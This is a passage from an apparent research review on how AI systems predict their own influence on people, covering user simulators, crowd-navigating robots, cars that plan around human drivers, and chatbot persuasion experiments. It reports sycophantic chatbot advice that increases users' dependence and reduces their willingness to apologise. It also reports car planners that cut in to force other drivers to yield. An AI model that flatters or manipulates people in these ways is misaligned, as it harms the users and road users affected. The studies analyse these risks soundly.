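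Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the distortion consists of one factor for each turn. Each factor is the probability of the label before the assistant's reply divided by its probability after the reply, both calculated from the old assistant's logs. In the example, the factor for a purchase is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the simulated rate is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The factors multiply, so small distortions at each turn can become large over a long conversation.

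A second theorem concerns the variance of the results when an evaluator tries to correct the simulation by giving more weight to conversations that real users would be more likely to have. The correct weight is again a product with one factor per turn, and the factors vary when the new assistant behaves differently from the old one. If each factor has a variance of at least 0.1, the variance of the weight is at least 1.6 after 10 turns and 116 after 50, so a few simulated conversations would dominate the result. This happens even if the simulator reproduces the logged users perfectly, because the variance comes from the difference between the two assistants.

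Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Developers can use only labels that describe the user before the conversation starts, such as the user's goal or level of patience. A tester can then ask for an impatient user but cannot guarantee an angry one, since a good assistant may prevent the anger.
- They can label the user's state at each turn, based only on the conversation so far. The simulator learns to write this state before it writes the user's message.
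- They can keep the labels based on whole conversations but also tell the simulator which assistant it is facing, for example by giving it that assistant's instructions.

The first test used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Real users wrote an average of 4.31 messages per conversation, compared with 7.37 for a simulator trained on summaries of whole conversations and 4.78 for one with turn-by-turn states. The turn-by-turn method improved the content of the messages less. Real users gradually refined their requests in 48.4% of cases, compared with 28.7% for the simulator trained on summaries and 30.2% for the one with turn-by-turn states. To approximate the first remedy, the researchers trained another simulator on traits such as how familiar the user was with computers, and it wrote 5.19 messages per conversation. A language model had inferred these traits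 from whole conversations, so the old assistant's behaviour could still have affected them.

In the second test, the simulators learned from shoppers' conversations with nine assistants and then talked to four assistants that were not in the training data. One of the four was very terse, and another was verbose and academic. The table compares the simulators with real shoppers who talked to these two assistants.

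| User | Words per message, terse assistant | Negative sentiment, terse assistant | Negative sentiment, verbose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 11.7 | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| Simulator with whole-conversation labels | 25.4 | 26.8% | 18.0% |
| Same labels, plus the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| Simulator with turn-by-turn states | 14.1 | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Turn-by-turn states, plus the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% | 13.6% |

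The last two columns show how much each simulator's reaction depended on the assistant. Real shoppers were about equally negative with both assistants, while the standard simulator was 8.8 points more negative with the terse one. A developer who relied on that simulator would conclude that terseness annoys people. Combining turn-by-turn states with the assistant's instructions removed almost all of this error.

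Tennenholtz and colleagues also measured the total number of words each user wrote, as a stand-in for the weights in the theorem. With the standard simulator, the variance of this total was 1.76 times that of real users in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six turns or more. With the combined method, the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.07.

Adding the assistant's instructions to turn-by-turn states helped, which is surprising because real shoppers saw only the assistant's replies. In theory, the conversation should have been enough. Perhaps the simulator had not fully learned how people respond to terse replies and used the instructions to compensate. If so, the method may work less well with an assistant whose instructions do not describe its actual behaviour.

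### Whether simulated users react as real users do

Many developers instruct an ordinary assistant to play a user instead of training a simulator, and these simulated users tend to be too easy to help. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a benchmark in which a user needs the agent's help to complete a task. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. Its success rate with simulators trained for the purpose was closer to its rate with real users, differing by at most 10.3 percentage points.

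In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to assistant training, which rewards models for being clear and cooperative. They trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's side. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on mathematics and programming tasks, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

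In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant responded oddly by saying it did not know and asking the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of cases and otherwise tended to answer its own question. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role in 80% of cases and UserLM-8b in 94%. The test has no figure for real users, so it is unclear how often a person would have offered an answer.

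UserLM-8b may have some look-ahead bias. Its training data included a summary of each user's goal, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. If the assistant in that conversation had changed what the user wanted, the summary could describe the changed goal as the user's original goal. Naous and colleagues kept the summaries general, which should limit this effect.

These studies show that simulated users can be too cooperative overall, which is a different fault from ignoring the assistant's influence. A simulator that made every assistant score 20 points too high would still correctly predict the effect of replacing one assistant with another. To detect whether a simulator ignores the assistant's influence, researchers have to compare real and simulated users across at least two assistants.

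Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed the dataset *ConvApparel* for this comparison. They paid 897 participants to do shopping tasks and randomly assigned each task to a good or a bad recommender. The bad one misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete product information. Participants reported more frustration with it (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38). Because the assignment was random, differences between the shoppers cannot explain these gaps.

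The researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the good recommender and had them talk to the bad one. They fine-tuned one simulator on the conversations and gave another a few similar conversations as examples at each turn. Both showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had. A simulator given only instructions matched the change in real shoppers' behaviour less well. Data from one assistant can therefore help a model predict how people react to another.

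The same simulators were easy to tell apart from people. A trained classifier identified simulated conversations with 99% accuracy, and a simple method based on counts of words and word pairs reached 92%. A simulator can therefore react in roughly the right direction without sounding like a real person, so a score for how human it sounds is a poor guide to how well it predicts an assistant's influence.

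This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the bad recommender was designed to be obviously bad, so reacting to it is easier than reacting to the personality differences that Zhang and colleagues studied. Second, a language model estimated users' frustration from the text, and its estimates correlated only weakly with participants' own reports (about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human readers did no better. The test therefore covers the frustration that people express in writing, which may differ from what they feel.

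Smaller differences between assistants have exposed errors in both directions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only prompts for making them, but the simulated user gave both similarly positive feedback. This is a single example, but it shows how a simulated user's reaction can fail to depend on what the assistant does.

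A simulator can also depend too much on the assistant. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), one simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. The simulator had been using the assistant's replies as a record of what it had already tried. A method that made the simulator track its own history reduced the spread of its results across five assistant styles from 12.4 points to 2.0. Real users may also lose track after terse replies, so a very small spread may not be realistic.

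*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant trained to ask useful questions by practicing on simulated users, who became impatient according to a fixed formula. Real participants answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, which the simulation had not allowed for. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have given enough useful information. If so, good early questions make people less willing to answer later ones, and a patience formula that ignores what the user has already communicated won't account for this effect.

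Frontier models do better when the task is to spot a bad reply. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users criticise an assistant at the same points in a conversation as real users did. It used an F1 score, which combined the share of simulated criticisms that matched real ones with the share of real criticisms that the simulator reproduced. A simulator that criticised every reply would score about 54 out of 100. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79 when given only instructions. Gemma 3 27B scored 72 with instructions and 74 after training on real users' messages.

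This result goes against the idea that better assistants are always worse simulators, but the test may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also classified which real and simulated messages counted as criticism. The test was also open-loop, meaning that the simulator received the real conversation so far at each turn, so an error in one simulated message could not affect the next. In a closed-loop conversation, a simulated user that fails to object to a bad answer may lead the assistant further in the wrong direction.

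Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites Chen's finding that simulated customers understate real differences between groups. It also cites Kirk and colleagues' finding of similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, so simulated people do not always understate effects. These studies differ in their tasks and measures, and none establishes a general rate at which simulators miss an assistant's influence.

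The choice of simulator affects how well a trained assistant works for real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a model that was only instructed to play a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no detectable improvement. The copy trained with a simulator based on real users' messages won 58%. The first copy's higher scores with its own simulated user during training did not carry over to people.

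### Forecasting replies to several drafts

The studies so far test predictions of how people respond to some other system. Very few studies have a model write several versions of its own message and predict the user's reply to each. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this with an assistant based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The assistant writes a draft and predicts what the user would say about it. If it predicts dissatisfaction, it revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times, before showing the user anything. When it lacks information only the user has, it can ask a question instead.

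Training such a forecaster is difficult because a real user replies only to the draft that the assistant shows. Zeng and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model to simulate the user. After each conversation, they asked it how it would have replied to the discarded drafts and trained the assistant to predict those replies too. The assistant thus learned from responses to its own messages, whereas a model that learns only from other speakers' messages risks the self-delusion described earlier. The simulated user's context included the assistant's earlier drafts and predictions from that round, which a real user would never see, so its answers only approximate the replies that each draft would have received on its own.

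Learning to predict replies improved the assistant's results in all six comparisons, which covered mathematics, programming and writing. In mathematics, the assistant solved 79.6% of problems when trained with the full method, 77.8% without prediction training, and 74.1% without the drafting loop. The difference between the first two is about the size of the statistical error, so the improvement across all six comparisons is stronger evidence than any single result. With prediction training, the user also had to write 8% fewer replies in programming and 17% fewer in writing.

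Prediction training made the assistant's predictions more accurate. In programming, their word overlap with the user's actual reply scored 43.8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.8 without the training. Some of this gain may come from learning the simulated user's stock phrases. The score also covers only replies to the final draft, so it does not show whether the assistant correctly predicted how replies would differ between drafts. Its revisions in mathematics improved the answers more after prediction training, which is indirect evidence that it did so to some extent.

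Zeng and colleagues did not test the assistant with people, and they call such a study the most important next step. Their assistant learned to predict a model from its own family, and that model may approve of drafts that a person would reject.

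## Experiments with people around robots and cars

Experiments with real people are better than simulations for testing whether a machine correctly predicts its own influence. One of the first large experiments put a robot in a university dining hall at lunchtime to test an explanation of why robots stop in crowds.

### Why perfect forecasts can leave a robot stuck

In 2010 the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*. In complex enough surroundings, a robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even where a person could have walked through. Many engineers blamed uncertainty, because forecasts of a pedestrian's position get less precise further into the future, and within seconds the places where somebody might be can cover the whole floor. If uncertainty were the cause, more precise forecasts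 would keep the robot from freezing.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect forecasts would not. The planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost,

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) p(f₁, …, f_n | z) df₁ … df_n.

Here f₁ to f_n are the paths of n pedestrians, z is what the robot has observed so far, and the cost c combines the length of the robot's path f_R with penalties for collisions. The forecast p does not depend on f_R, so it is a marginal prediction. With perfect foresight, p puts all its weight on the paths the pedestrians will take. Even then, each extra pedestrian leaves less of the fixed floor area free, and the cost of the best remaining path rises until no free path is left. Uncertainty makes this worse because it spreads each pedestrian's predicted position over more of the floor.

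Suppose four people walk side by side down a corridor 3 metres wide, each taking up half a metre. This leaves 1 metre of free width, split into five gaps of 20 centimetres, and a robot 60 centimetres wide fits through none of them. If they move closer together, the free metre becomes a single gap and the robot can pass. A planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot find this solution, however accurately it forecasts those paths.

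"Perfect" forecasts in this argument are therefore right only about what people will do if the robot does not affect them. A perfect interventional prediction, of what the four would do if the robot came towards them, might well include the gap. Trautman's evidence that people make room includes a recording of pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder and spreading apart for somebody coming the other way.

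### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman considers two ways to include the robot's influence. The first forecasts the pedestrians' paths given the robot's path, assuming that everybody gives way. He rejects it because the robot would act as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The second treats the robot as one more pedestrian and forecasts all the paths jointly.

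His joint model is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and here each curve is one person's path across the floor. The model starts with a separate process for the robot and for each person, updated with their positions so far, and multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) × p(f_R | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(f_n | z).

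The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term is a product with one factor for each pair of paths at each moment,

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two people would be in the same spot, 0.40 if they would be a distance h apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance. Combinations of paths that nearly collide become very improbable, while combinations in which everybody bends a little keep most of their probability.

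The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, observes what people do, and repeats the calculation. Its plan is therefore a forecast of what it would do if it were a pedestrian. The robot assumes that people will make room. If someone doesn't, their observed movements gradually outweigh that assumption, and the robot goes around them. An extended version considers several possible destinations for each person, learned from where diners tended to linger.

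In the model, people make room for a robot as they do for one another. Recordings of pedestrians cannot test this assumption because they contain no robot.

### The dining-hall experiment

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the model at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through the area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the positions of the five most likely to collide with the robot. Signs at the doors warned diners about the filming and the robot, but nobody told them how to behave.

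The robot's first version had a camera about 90 centimetres off the ground and a laptop on top, and diners hardly noticed it once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The team then enlarged it to roughly the volume of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. People can only make room for a robot they have noticed, so a correct forecast of how they would move around the second version would have been wrong for the first.

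Over about three months the researchers completed 488 runs, out of around 800 attempted. They compared the two joint models with three alternatives:

- a non-cooperative planner, which used the same forecasts of people's destinations as the extended joint model but had no interaction term
- a reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it judged safe, and stopped if no speed was safe
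- six people who steered the robot by remote control, for a total of 85 runs.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, the operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs, the basic joint model in 28% and the extended joint model in 19%.

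However, some planners faced denser crowds than others. The table groups the published counts of unsafe runs by each run's average crowd density.

| People per square metre | Non-cooperative | Basic joint model | Extended joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest densities | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| Up to about 0.55 | 29 of 57 | 7 of 33 | 10 of 71 |
| About 0.55 to 0.8 | 36 of 42 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 16 |
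| Above 0.8 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 14 | 5 of 5 |
| All runs | 80 of 126 | 25 of 89 | 21 of 108 |

Almost half of the non-cooperative planner's runs took place above 0.55 people per square metre, compared with about a fifth of the extended joint model's. If the joint models had faced the non-cooperative planner's mix of densities and kept their own rates of unsafe runs within each density band, the basic model would have been unsafe in about 43% of runs and the extended one in about 32%. This adjustment reduces the extended model's advantage over the non-cooperative planner from threefold to twofold. The difference is still large, and most of it comes from the interaction term rather than from knowing people's destinations.

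Trautman, Ma and colleagues also report that the extended model performed comparably with human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre, where diners stood shoulder to shoulder. The two took similar times to cross the room, but the model was less safe. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all five of its runs were unsafe, while the human operators never needed an emergency stop.

Because the non-cooperative planner left out the robot's influence on people, it found no path between the diners and tried to creep along the walls. This was dangerous in a confined space because the robot could not steer precisely enough. The planner seldom failed by driving into the crowd.

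In the dining hall, the reactive planner never had an unsafe run, but it completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. In denser crowds, it stopped and waited for people to leave. It made a new plan about ten times a second, using forecasts only half a second long. The same approach did very well in ordinary simulated traffic.

Some of the joint models' success may have come from how the robot moved. When its path was blocked, the robot kept turning on the spot to look for an opening under the extended model, but stopped completely under the reactive planner. The researchers say people find a motionless robot hard to interpret, since it might be waiting for them or switched off. If the reactive planner had kept the robot visibly moving, more diners might have stepped aside, even without the planner forecasting their reactions. The operator's presence probably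 affected the diners too, although the team tried to keep conditions the same for every planner.

### Mistimed pace in thinner crowds

Freezing is the extreme case of a more common fault. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) point out in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that robots also perform badly near people when there is plenty of room. They may move too slowly or push in too quickly. The dining-hall counts support the point that robots perform badly even with plenty of room. Below about 0.55 people per square metre, excluding the emptiest periods, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 51% of runs and the extended joint model in 14%. The ratio between these rates was larger than in denser crowds.

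Sun, Trautman and Murphey offer an explanation based on *flexibility*, a person's willingness to depart from the path they would take if nobody else were there. They simulate a robot and a pedestrian who approach a doorway from opposite sides, with room for both to pass. A robot that forecasts the pedestrian's path before planning its own predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, so it makes an unnecessary detour. A robot that forecasts both paths jointly can still go wrong if its forecast keeps the pedestrian's flexibility fixed at its open-room level. It then predicts that the pedestrian will slow down before the door and dash through, and plans a similarly aggressive move. When the forecast lets both flexibilities change as the two come closer, each yields a little and they pass through together.

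This adds a requirement to the earlier account of interventional prediction. The robot has to predict when somebody will make room and by how much, as well as whether they will. But the doorway is a single simulated case. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, suggest using crowd simulations to rule planners out. A planner that freezes or collides in simulation will probably fail among people, but success in simulation is much weaker evidence that it will work among them. By that standard, one planner that had learned by trial and error failed because it froze, and another because it collided too often.

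### Cars that plan for a driver's reaction

A merging car often has to deal with only one driver at a time, so its planner can model that driver's choices in more detail. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues assume that the driver approximately maximises a reward, a score for how well the drive is going. They estimate this reward from examples of human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make the observed behaviour close to optimal.

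In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the starting point is a game between car and driver in which neither knows the other's reward. Solving that game is impractical, and people do not follow its equilibria in everyday tasks anyway. Sadigh therefore assumes that the car picks a plan u_R and the driver responds with the best plan for themselves:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H).

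The car then looks for the u_R that maximises its own reward, R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). This is a nested optimisation, because evaluating any plan for the car requires solving the driver's problem first. To improve a plan, the computer needs to know how the car's reward changes with it:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (du_H*/du_R).

The last term is the car's influence on the driver. A planner that forgets its influence leaves this term out. Sadigh calculates it by implicit differentiation, which gives how much the driver's best response changes when the car's plan changes slightly. The car drives the first step of its plan and then calculates a new plan.

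An invented example shows the effect of the missing term. A car noses into the next lane by an amount x, and the driver behind slows by an amount s. The driver minimizes s² + (x − s)², where the first part is the nuisance of slowing and the second is the discomfort of being too close, so the driver's best response is s = x/2. The car's reward is s − x², because it benefits from the gap but takes a risk by nosing in. If the planner treats s as fixed, any move only adds risk, so it chooses x = 0 and waits. If it substitutes s = x/2, the reward becomes x/2 − x², which is highest at x = 1/4. The car noses in, the driver slows by 1/8, and the car's reward is 1/16. If the driver is looking at a phone and does not slow, the same move gives the car a reward of −1/16.

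In Sadigh and colleagues' work, the planner found several ways to influence drivers. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and it blocked two lanes to make them move into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. The researchers also sought to make a driver speed up. The planner found these manoeuvres by optimisation, without anyone programming them as signals, although in several cases the researchers had chosen the effect.

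People then drove the other car in a simulator, and the results suggest that the planner could change real drivers' behavior as intended too. This is evidence that the influence in the model corresponds to influence on people, at least in brief encounters. However, volunteers in a simulator risk no injury, so they may yield more or less readily than they would on a road.

The model also needs an estimate of the other driver's style or attention. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car gets this estimate by acting, for example by inching forward at an intersection, and observing how the driver responds. This identified the kind of driver significantly better than passive observation did. In the merging example, the car could make a small, reversible move before committing itself, to test whether the driver behind would make room or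 press ahead.

The model still makes the awkward assumption that the driver responds to moves the car has not made yet, as in the conditional forecasts that Tang and colleagues tested. Short plans and frequent replanning limit the resulting error, because the modelled driver then knows only a little of the car's future in advance.

### Courtesy and drivers who adapt

The more accurately a car predicts that people will give way, the more it can gain by making them do so. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later summary of Sadigh's work, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, see the assertiveness as a problem because cars that account for their influence start to cut people off. Cars that ignored their influence could have entirely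 selfish objectives without much harm, because they stayed out of everybody's way.

Their remedy leaves the forecast alone and changes the objective. The car pays a penalty for the extra cost that it imposes on the other driver:

courtesy penalty = λ × max{0, driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in the alternative}.

In the nosing-in example, the driver's cost after the best response is x²/2, and it would be zero if the car were not there. With λ = 2, the car maximises x/2 − 2x². It still noses in to influence the driver, but by 1/8 instead of 1/4, which cuts the driver's cost to a quarter of what it was.

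In simulations, raising λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, and at higher speeds it merged behind the other driver instead of in front. A car turning left waited for oncoming traffic, whereas the selfish version forced that traffic to brake. Sun, Zhan and colleagues also fitted their model to NGSIM, a set of recordings of real traffic. Adding the courtesy term brought its trajectories significantly closer to the human drivers', which suggests that people already give some consideration to how their driving inconveniences others.

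A courteous car's behavior depends on the alternative used to judge whether it inconveniences other drivers. In one simulation, a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of the courteous car, which was coming from the left. If the alternative was a road without the car, or a car devoted to helping, the courteous car slowed down and let the human go first. If the alternative was a car that carried on as before, going first caused no extra inconvenience, so the courteous car went first. Someone has to choose the alternative by deciding what other drivers are entitled to, which better predictions can't determine.

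Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, object that most such planners expect people to react the same way every time. They ran one study in which 11 people interacted with a drone and another in which 20 people drove a simulated car alongside an autonomous one, with more than 25 repeated interactions. Existing methods influenced participants in the first few interactions, but over time participants adapted and began to avoid or ignore the machine. For example, a driver who has braked for several merging autonomous cars may accelerate to keep the next one out.

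An interventional prediction can therefore be correct at the first meeting and wrong by the twentieth, partly because the car acted on it. Sagheb and colleagues address this with a planner that also estimates how its present actions will change the person's future strategy. In both studies, it maintained its influence better than the earlier methods. However, they define influence as a change in people's behaviour that raises the robot's reward, so a robot can succeed by this measure without benefiting the people around it.

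### Incidents on public roads

Apparent examples of both errors have occurred on public roads. In 2015 the New York Times reported that one of Google's first test cars could not get through a four-way stop in 2009. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, while they kept inching forward. Google's engineers later made such cars edge forward to signal that they were about to go, so other drivers could react.

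The opposite error occurred in February 2016 in Mountain View, California. A Google test car had moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags blocked its path. It let some traffic pass, then moved back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 miles per hour and hit the side of a bus travelling at about 15 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt. Google's monthly report said the car had detected the bus and predicted it would yield. The company accepted some responsibility and changed its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than cars do.

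The public account does not show that the car treated its own move as evidence, although its behavior resembles that of the reckless car in the merging example. The planner could have predicted what the bus driver would do if the car pulled out, but overestimated how likely buses are to yield. Google's remedy fits that explanation. The test driver, a person with an ordinary understanding of cause and effect, had also been watching the bus and expected it to slow down or stop.

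Stationary cars are just as hard to interpret. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the power cut had produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. If that is right, better forecasts of other drivers would have done little to get the cars moving, even though an observer might have concluded that the cars expected nobody to let them through.

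To establish that a car forgot its own influence, an investigator would need the forecasts it made at the time and would have to check whether they changed when its plan did. Companies seldom publish these records. Single incidents also can't show how often the error occurs, because nobody reports the many times a car correctly predicted that a bus would yield. Errors that cause collisions are also more visible than errors that make a car wait too long, because collisions have to go into an official crash report, while waiting usually leaves no public record unless the car blocks a street.

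## Experiments with people advised by chatbots

A chatbot that forgets its own influence makes a serious mistake only if its words change what people believe or do. Researchers can test for such influence more easily with chatbots than with cars on public roads, because they can randomly assign what each person hears.

### A forecast that makes a student quit

In this invented example, a study assistant gives a student a 60% chance of quitting a course because 60% of similar students in its records quit, none of whom had heard a forecast. The assistant tells the student, "You will probably quit." This news discourages some students, and 70% of those who hear it quit. The forecast looks right because most of them quit, but the assistant caused some of them to quit.

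To measure the effect, the developers need a comparison group of students for whom the assistant makes the same forecast but doesn't share it. Suppose they take 1,000 students with a forecast 60% chance of quitting and choose 500 at random to hear the forecast. If about 350 of those 500 quit, compared with about 300 of the other 500, hearing the forecast raises the quitting rate by 10 percentage points. Students with a better forecast would be the wrong comparison because fewer of them would have quit even without hearing it. A third group could have an equally long conversation about something else, to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of attention.

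The average can hide opposite reactions. Suppose the forecast raises the quitting rate from 60% to 85% among students who doubt themselves, and lowers it from 60% to 55% among an equal number of stubborn students. The average is still 70%, which is wrong for both groups. To detect this, the developers would have to measure self-doubt before the assistant gives its forecast, since the forecast may create doubt.

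### Advice that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how far people follow a chatbot with a bad record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. With some participants it argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, and with others it argued for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth question it disagreed with every participant.

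In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many people adopted the model's answer to this question.

| Participants | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
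|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answer after each question | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, never told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, told the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Confident, never told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, people relied much less on a model that had been wrong, although most unsure participants still followed it. Feedback also led confident participants to give up correct answers more often. Those who had seen the model proved right four times did so in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for those without such proof.

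Participants' opinions of the model mostly matched how much they relied on it, with some exceptions. In the first experiment, 61% of those advised by the always-wrong model took its advice on the fifth question, yet afterwards the group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. An assistant that judged its influence only by users' ratings of its reliability could therefore underestimate how much it sways them.

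These experiments had no control group that answered a second time without advice. Jones and colleagues used each person's confidence to estimate how often they would switch by chance, which was about 40% for unsure participants and 3% for confident ones. The 61% for unsure participants is therefore only about 21 points above chance, while the 48% for confident ones is about 45 points above it. The third experiment also had a firmer comparison, in which some participants saw only a line naming the model's answer. The line persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

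In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five questions, people ended up with the answer their advisor argued for in 83% of cases when the advisor was GPT-5 and in 65% when it was another participant.

### Changes of stance and of conviction

Counting changed answers misses people who keep their answer but become less sure of it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of change in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 participants rated claims on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response and rated the claims again. Somebody who moves from 80 to 60 after the AI disputes a claim has shifted 20 points towards the AI without switching sides.

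Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of responses. In another 37.7%, they moved towards the AI without switching, because it strengthened a view they already held or weakened an opposing one. They did not move in 22.1% and moved away from the AI in 19.3%. Counting only switches would have missed most of the responses that moved towards the AI.

Hedged responses ("I'm not sure") moved people an average of 10.6 points towards the AI, emphatic ones ("undoubtedly") 13.2 points, and plain statements 15.6 points. Plain statements also produced more switches than hedged ones, but emphatic statements did not. Responses with more facts, figures and sources were more persuasive. People moved further on factual claims, where the AI was always correct, than on matters of opinion.

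These comparisons between wordings are sound because each participant saw every wording in random order. The totals are less certain. Nobody rated a claim twice without reading a response in between, so some movement in both directions may be ordinary inconsistency. Participants also mistook which side the AI was on in about a tenth of cases, which added to the share who moved away. That share falls to 12.2% when movement is measured against the side they thought the AI was on.

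In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations made people follow its predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, without detectably changing people's accuracy. They asked 320 people to judge from a short profile either whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations increased reliance even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

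The students in those profiles never saw the predictions, so the experiment measures how a forecast about a student influences someone like a teacher who reads it. That influence is a second way a forecast could affect whether the student passes.

### Sycophantic advice and willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in chatbots' advice about personal conflicts. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

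In two further experiments, 804 and 801 participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. The table gives the difference a sycophantic reply made, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 |

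The effects were weakest for real conflicts, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives. A forecaster trained on the imagined conflicts would overestimate a chatbot's influence in real ones.

Because people don't always act on their intentions, Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing a letter for a study is easier than apologising in person, and the experiment does not show how many of the 800 people later tried to repair their relationships.

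There was no neutral group either, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So the gap between the two versions could come from flattery, criticism or both. An assistant choosing between two replies should predict this gap, but the gap does not show what would have happened if the person had never consulted a chatbot.

Neither a warm tone nor a label naming the source detectably changed these judgments. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. They also rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to seek advice again after receiving them, so training a system on users' approval would encourage flattery.

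### Predicting how far one person will move

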